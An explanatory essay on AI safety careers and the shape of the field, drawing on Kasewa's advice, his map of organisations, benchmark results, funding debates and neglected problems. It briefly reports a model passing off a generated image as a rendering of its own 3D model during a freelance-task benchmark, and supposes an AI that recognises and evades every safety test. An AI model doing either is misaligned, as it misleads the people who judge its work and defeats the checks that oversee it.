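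Some of this waste comes from people applying to the wrong programmes. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts fellowships by how ready an applicant should be, with MATS in the most advanced group and SPAR a step below, so that programmes can point rejected applicants to a more suitable one. An adviser can suggest a suitable programme before someone spends 22 hours on a form, and this is probably how a call most helps an applicant of middling strength.

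The advisers' answer about transferable skills is most convincing for someone who keeps a paid job while applying, and offers little to someone who has already resigned. Kasewa would answer that research fellowships are only one way to enter the field, since he thinks it is short of founders, grantmakers, research leads and support staff. That helps an experienced manager, but a new graduate can't usually start as a grantmaker or a research lead.

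## His account of the AI safety field and its shortages

Kasewa's advice to look beyond research fellowships draws on his overview of the whole field, which he posted on the EA Forum as a "scrappy note". He called it very incomplete but good for getting one's bearings. He wrote it in October 2025 or later, since he mentions a test of AI systems that came out that month.

### A map sorted by independence

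In the note, Kasewa starts with technical work, arranging most of it by distance from the companies building the most advanced AI. He then covers policy, training, funding and several smaller areas. The first five rows of the table cover technical work.

| Part of the field | What people there do | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Safety research on their own models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
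| Partners of the companies | Research and testing in collaboration with them | METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Outside investigators | Study the leading models, apparently without working directly with their makers | Palisade, FAR AI, Center for AI Safety |
| Other technical bets | Pursue different lines of research from the companies | ARC, Timaeus, LawZero, university groups |
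| Hardware | Safety work that isn't software | FlexHEG, TamperSec |
| Policy and advocacy | Advise governments, campaign, write company policy | RAND, GovAI, MIRI, the companies' policy teams |
| Field-building | Recruit, train and house people, help new organisations start | MATS, BlueDot, Constellation |
| Funding | Make grants or invest | Open Philanthropy, EA Funds, Halcyon |
| Smaller areas | Study worlds with many powerful AI systems, digital minds, life after AGI | CLR, Eleos, Forethought |
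| Businesses | Try to make safety work pay | Goodfire, Gray Swan |

Kasewa wants readers to ask different questions about safety researchers depending on how closely they work with the AI companies. He thinks some of the companies' own safety work is directly useful, some is useful only for by-products such as datasets and negative results, and some is a distraction, so newcomers have to learn to tell which is which. For the companies' partners, the questions are what they and the companies do together and what their theory of change is, meaning how the work is supposed to reduce the danger. For people pursuing other technical bets, he asks why they chose that work. They may have seen something others missed, or they may have picked what suits their strengths or their grants.

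The sorting reflects a trade-off between access to models and freedom to publish. A team inside a company can study a model before release and change how the company trains it, but the company has a say in what the team publishes. Outsiders can publish results that embarrass the company, though they may have no more access to the model than a paying customer. Universities can also host independent work, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety research moving to companies and to nonprofits that have more resources than universities and move faster.

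The map doesn't show who funds what. An organisation can have little to do with the AI companies and still depend on donations from people who own shares in them. One reader of the note also wanted the map to match threat models (accounts of how AI might cause disaster) to the organisations that address them. Without that, a newcomer can find METR's place on the map but can't tell which dangers nobody is working on.

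### Two tests of AI at work

As an example of the more independent groups' work, Kasewa cited a finding by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that AI systems could complete only 2.5% of remote-work tasks. He contrasted it with GDPval, OpenAI's own test, where models had a win rate of almost 50% against professionals.

The 2.5% comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from 240 jobs that freelancers had done for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. One job is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. A score of 2.5% means that they accepted its work on six of the 240 jobs. The average job took a person 28.9 hours, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, although half took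 less than 11.5.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks for OpenAI's test, which cover 44 occupations, according to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). A typical task is to prepare a customer's price quotation as a spreadsheet, and the average task takes a person seven hours. An expert ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the near-50% result, but that figure included ties, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, so "win rate" slightly overstated it.

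The gap comes from the tests, not the choice of models. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval, counting ties, and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at different settings. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the kind of work. The freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index mostly call for design, video, audio or 3D models, and AI systems are much weaker at these than at the research and writing that make up most of GDPval. In the index's early rounds, the systems also had only an hour per job and lacked much of the relevant software. Fixing both did not help much at first, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

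Brand and Burnham also attributed some of the gap to the length of the freelance jobs, but later results make that doubtful. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models were no less likely to succeed on jobs that had taken people longer. Models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes.

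The two results are a poor example of what independence makes possible, because a company could have published either one. OpenAI published a test on which a rival's model came first. The Center for AI Safety built its test with the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote the paper and moved to Meta in 2025 to run its AI work.

Scores have risen a lot since Kasewa wrote. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance jobs, or 38 of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, an earlier figure that covered 218 jobs. Some of the rise reflects better conditions. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours and $150 per job, while the first systems had at most $30, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts. It still failed about five in six jobs. Automated judging can also mislead, since one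 automated judge rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one job GPT-5.5 had presented a generated picture as a rendering of its crude 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

The best GDPval result from human graders was in February 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a total of 74%. Current models would probably do better. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, but that version ranks models against one another and doesn't measure their win rate against people.

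Neither test includes talking with a client or searching through old files, which takes up much of an office day. Epoch AI tried something closer to this on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met an average of 65% of the requirements. That is much less than doing 65% of the jobs, because someone still has to finish a report that is missing a third of its requirements.

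### Why he doesn't look for the single best project

Kasewa ends his map by telling readers not to worry too much about finding the best thing to work on. His reason is defence in depth, the idea that many imperfect safeguards can together stop what none of them would stop alone. He considers a project worth doing if it has a plausible theory of change and is neglected or fills a gap.

The arithmetic is on his side if the safeguards fail independently. The chance that a disaster gets past all of them is then the product of their separate failure rates:

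$$P(\text{disaster}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Four safeguards that each fail 30% of the time let through only 0.8% of threats. Halving any one of the failure rates halves that share, so a person helps most by working on the safeguard they can improve most. Someone who is very good at computer security should work on that, even if another safeguard is better known.

But safeguards against AI may well fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something defeats all four at once, such as an AI system clever enough to recognise and evade every test. The overall risk is then about 5.8%. A fifth safeguard of the same kind would lower it only to 5.2%, while halving the chance of the shared failure would lower it to 3.3%. In that case some projects are much better than others, and "find a hole and patch it" is weak advice. Kasewa's view suits a newcomer choosing among several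 decent options better than it suits a funder dividing a large budget.

### Founders, grantmakers and people who can lead

In another forum post, Kasewa wrote that AI safety needs people everywhere but is shortest of founders, grantmakers, technical research leads, and people who develop policies and put them into practice. He also listed international cooperation and support staff of all kinds. He thinks employers look for ambition and low egos, as well as the judgement, knowledge and initiative that he advises job-seekers to demonstrate.

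He doesn't explain why these roles are scarce. A plausible reason is that when applicants far outnumber jobs, the field needs people who can add jobs more than it needs junior researchers to fill them. A founder can create ten jobs, a grantmaker can fund them and a research lead can supervise the people in them.

Figures on applicants fit this account. The policy institute GovAI reported 1,300 applicants for its winter 2026 fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*. The problem dates back at least to the early days of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, when *There should be more AI safety orgs* estimated that one hiring round had attracted enough good people to start a handful of new organisations.

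Favaloro makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main donors. He wrote that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held back its technical grants for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire technical grantmakers. When his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund, which points to a shortage of founders as well.

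The most direct challenge came from a commenter on Kasewa's post, who accepted his list but thought the people already existed and that funders and organisations were failing to back them quickly. The commenter wrote that fellowships receive tens of millions of dollars, while $10 million would pay for a team of 30 to 50 people working directly on advocacy, communications or analysis of threats. That comes to $200,000 to $333,000 per person, enough for a year or more of salary and overheads.

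Accounts from job-seekers and employers give this some support. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience who found entering the field the most complicated career move they had made. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, careers advisers told a web designer that the field needed skills like theirs, but the designer then saw little sign of that need. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* complains about how many steps a recruiter must take to get the names of another organisation's applicants, even when the applicants have agreed to this.

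The two diagnoses overlap more than the exchange suggests, because a shortage of people to read proposals is one cause of slow, cautious funding. But the commenter expects good teams to form at once if more money arrived now, while Favaloro's experience suggests that many would not be ready. He was writing about technical research, though, and the commenter mostly about advocacy. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from people describing their own hiring or job hunting, and none of it shows whether the field needs ten more grantmakers or a hundred.

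People also disagree about whether grantmaking should be a profession. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oli argues that specialising harms grantmakers because they lose touch with the work they judge. The funding platform Manifund already offers an alternative by giving experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to hand out, according to its *What makes a good "regrant"?* If Oli is right, the field needs its founders and researchers to spend a few hours a week on grants, and Kasewa's advisees should be slower to make a career of grantmaking.

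### Field-building as a first choice

The ARBOx students asked Kasewa when a technical person should switch to field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and training or supporting them. He replied that field-building "is not a consolation prize" and that people should do it if they care about AI going well and are better at it than at the alternatives.

Kasewa's main worry is incompetent field-builders. One who doesn't understand AI risk passes bad ideas to everyone in the group, and others later have to spend time correcting them. Worse, a strong newcomer, such as a physicist, who hears a poor argument at a first meeting may leave for good without telling anyone why. He is much less worried about operations work such as finance, offices and events, most of which he thinks people can learn on the job. A new events manager's mistakes, for example, are easy to see and fix.

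This argument for high standards is persuasive, but it is in tension with his advice on measuring success. He tells field-builders to choose a theory of change first, then count things such as how many people joined a course, finished it or entered a hackathon. A charming but bad teacher could do well on all of these. Testing whether participants can explain the main arguments and the objections to them would come closer to measuring what he cares about. He says he is no expert on such measures and refers people to BlueDot, which runs introductory courses.

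Fellowships already turn most applicants away, so a critic can accept all this and still say that the field has enough field-builders. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, which criticises 80,000 Hours among others, argues that the success rate that is best for the field is often not the best for the people trying to get in. Employers gain from a bigger choice of candidates, while the harm from failed attempts falls on the candidates. Kasewa's own list of shortages suggests answering this by training more of the people who are scarce. A programme that turned five experienced managers into research leads could do more to shorten the queue of applicants than one that introduced 500 students to the subject.

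### How long to back a new project

Kasewa responded to the same commenter's complaint about funders by describing how he thinks they behave, though he stressed that he isn't a grantmaker and was giving his intuition. He thinks they support a first-time project for one or two rounds, then move on to other newcomers and continue only with projects that used the money well and have something to show for it, even if that is a negative result. He said funders could wait three or even five rounds, but he didn't think it was obvious that the current limit was wrong.

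An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 30% of new projects are good, a good one has a 40% chance of producing something convincing in each round, and a poor one has a 10% chance. If a project has produced nothing after two rounds, the probability that it is good has dropped to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6^2}{0.3 \times 0.6^2 + 0.7 \times 0.9^2} = 16\%$$

A new applicant has a 30% chance of being good, so the funder should switch, even though a two-round limit will drop 36% of the good projects. Switching makes sense only while new applicants are plentiful and just as promising. If they run out, as Favaloro's search suggests they might, the funder should be more patient. The funder should also be more patient with research that takes years to produce anything, because two rounds without results are no evidence that such research has failed.

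Manifund's funding of Timaeus, a research group, shows the value of early bets. Manifund was the group's first funder, though not its largest, and the group started months earlier as a result. There is no comparable evidence for later funding rounds, because nobody sees what a project that lost its funding would have achieved in its fourth year.

Kasewa expects more money and a wider range of funders to lead to more approaches. The money may arrive faster than the field can use it. *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, a forum discussion from July 2026, includes the warning that no philanthropic field so young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has ever handled an influx this large. Giving existing teams longer grants would be one way to spend it without finding hundreds of new founders.

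### Problems he thinks people neglect

When the ARBOx students asked Kasewa which areas were most neglected, he said the question was hard and that people had many opinions on it. His answer included gradual disempowerment, what a flourishing future is and how to get one, and "making illegible problems legible".

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, states the first idea most fully. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A state that lives on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, and the same thing can happen in business and culture. The losses also make one another worse, since firms that no longer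 need workers can use their wealth to lobby for weaker legal protections for workers.

A sceptic can answer that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that AI systems which faithfully serve their users would warn them and help them resist. On this view, gradual disempowerment is mostly the familiar alignment problem. Kulveit and colleagues reply that good intentions can fail under competition, because a company that keeps people in charge of slow decisions loses business to one that doesn't, even if each company's AI does exactly as it is told. The disagreement is about whether people can act together in time. With AI scoring 15.8% on freelance jobs, workers still have plenty of bargaining power, but less than a year earlier the score was only 2.5%.

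Kasewa's own map has even fewer entries on the question of a flourishing future, listing only Forethought and MIT FutureTech for work on life after AGI. Most questions about that future can reasonably be left to the people who survive the transition, since they should be better placed to decide what they want. The exceptions are early decisions that are hard to reverse, such as who controls the most powerful systems.

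Kasewa refers to Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI alignment for many years, on illegible problems. In November 2025 Dai divided safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and politicians can understand, and illegible ones, which they can't. They are unlikely to allow the release of a system with a legible problem, such as one that helps users build weapons, until someone fixes it, but they may well allow the release of one with an illegible problem because they can't see it. One illegible problem that has long worried Dai is whether AI systems can reason well about philosophical questions. He argued that solving legible problems may therefore do little good or even some harm, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Explaining an obscure problem so that decision-makers take it seriously could be more valuable than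 solving a well-known one.

Dai assumes that developers wait for legible problems to be solved before releasing their systems. If competition makes them release anyway, solving those problems prevents harm directly and Dai's conclusion fails. His argument also conflicts with Kasewa's advice to patch any hole in the defences, since by Dai's reasoning patching the visible ones could make matters worse.

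If Dai is right, though, the funding pattern that Kasewa declined to criticise is part of the problem. Someone trying to explain a danger that few people understand may have little to show after one or two grants, and the grantmaker deciding whether to renew the funding may not understand the danger either.
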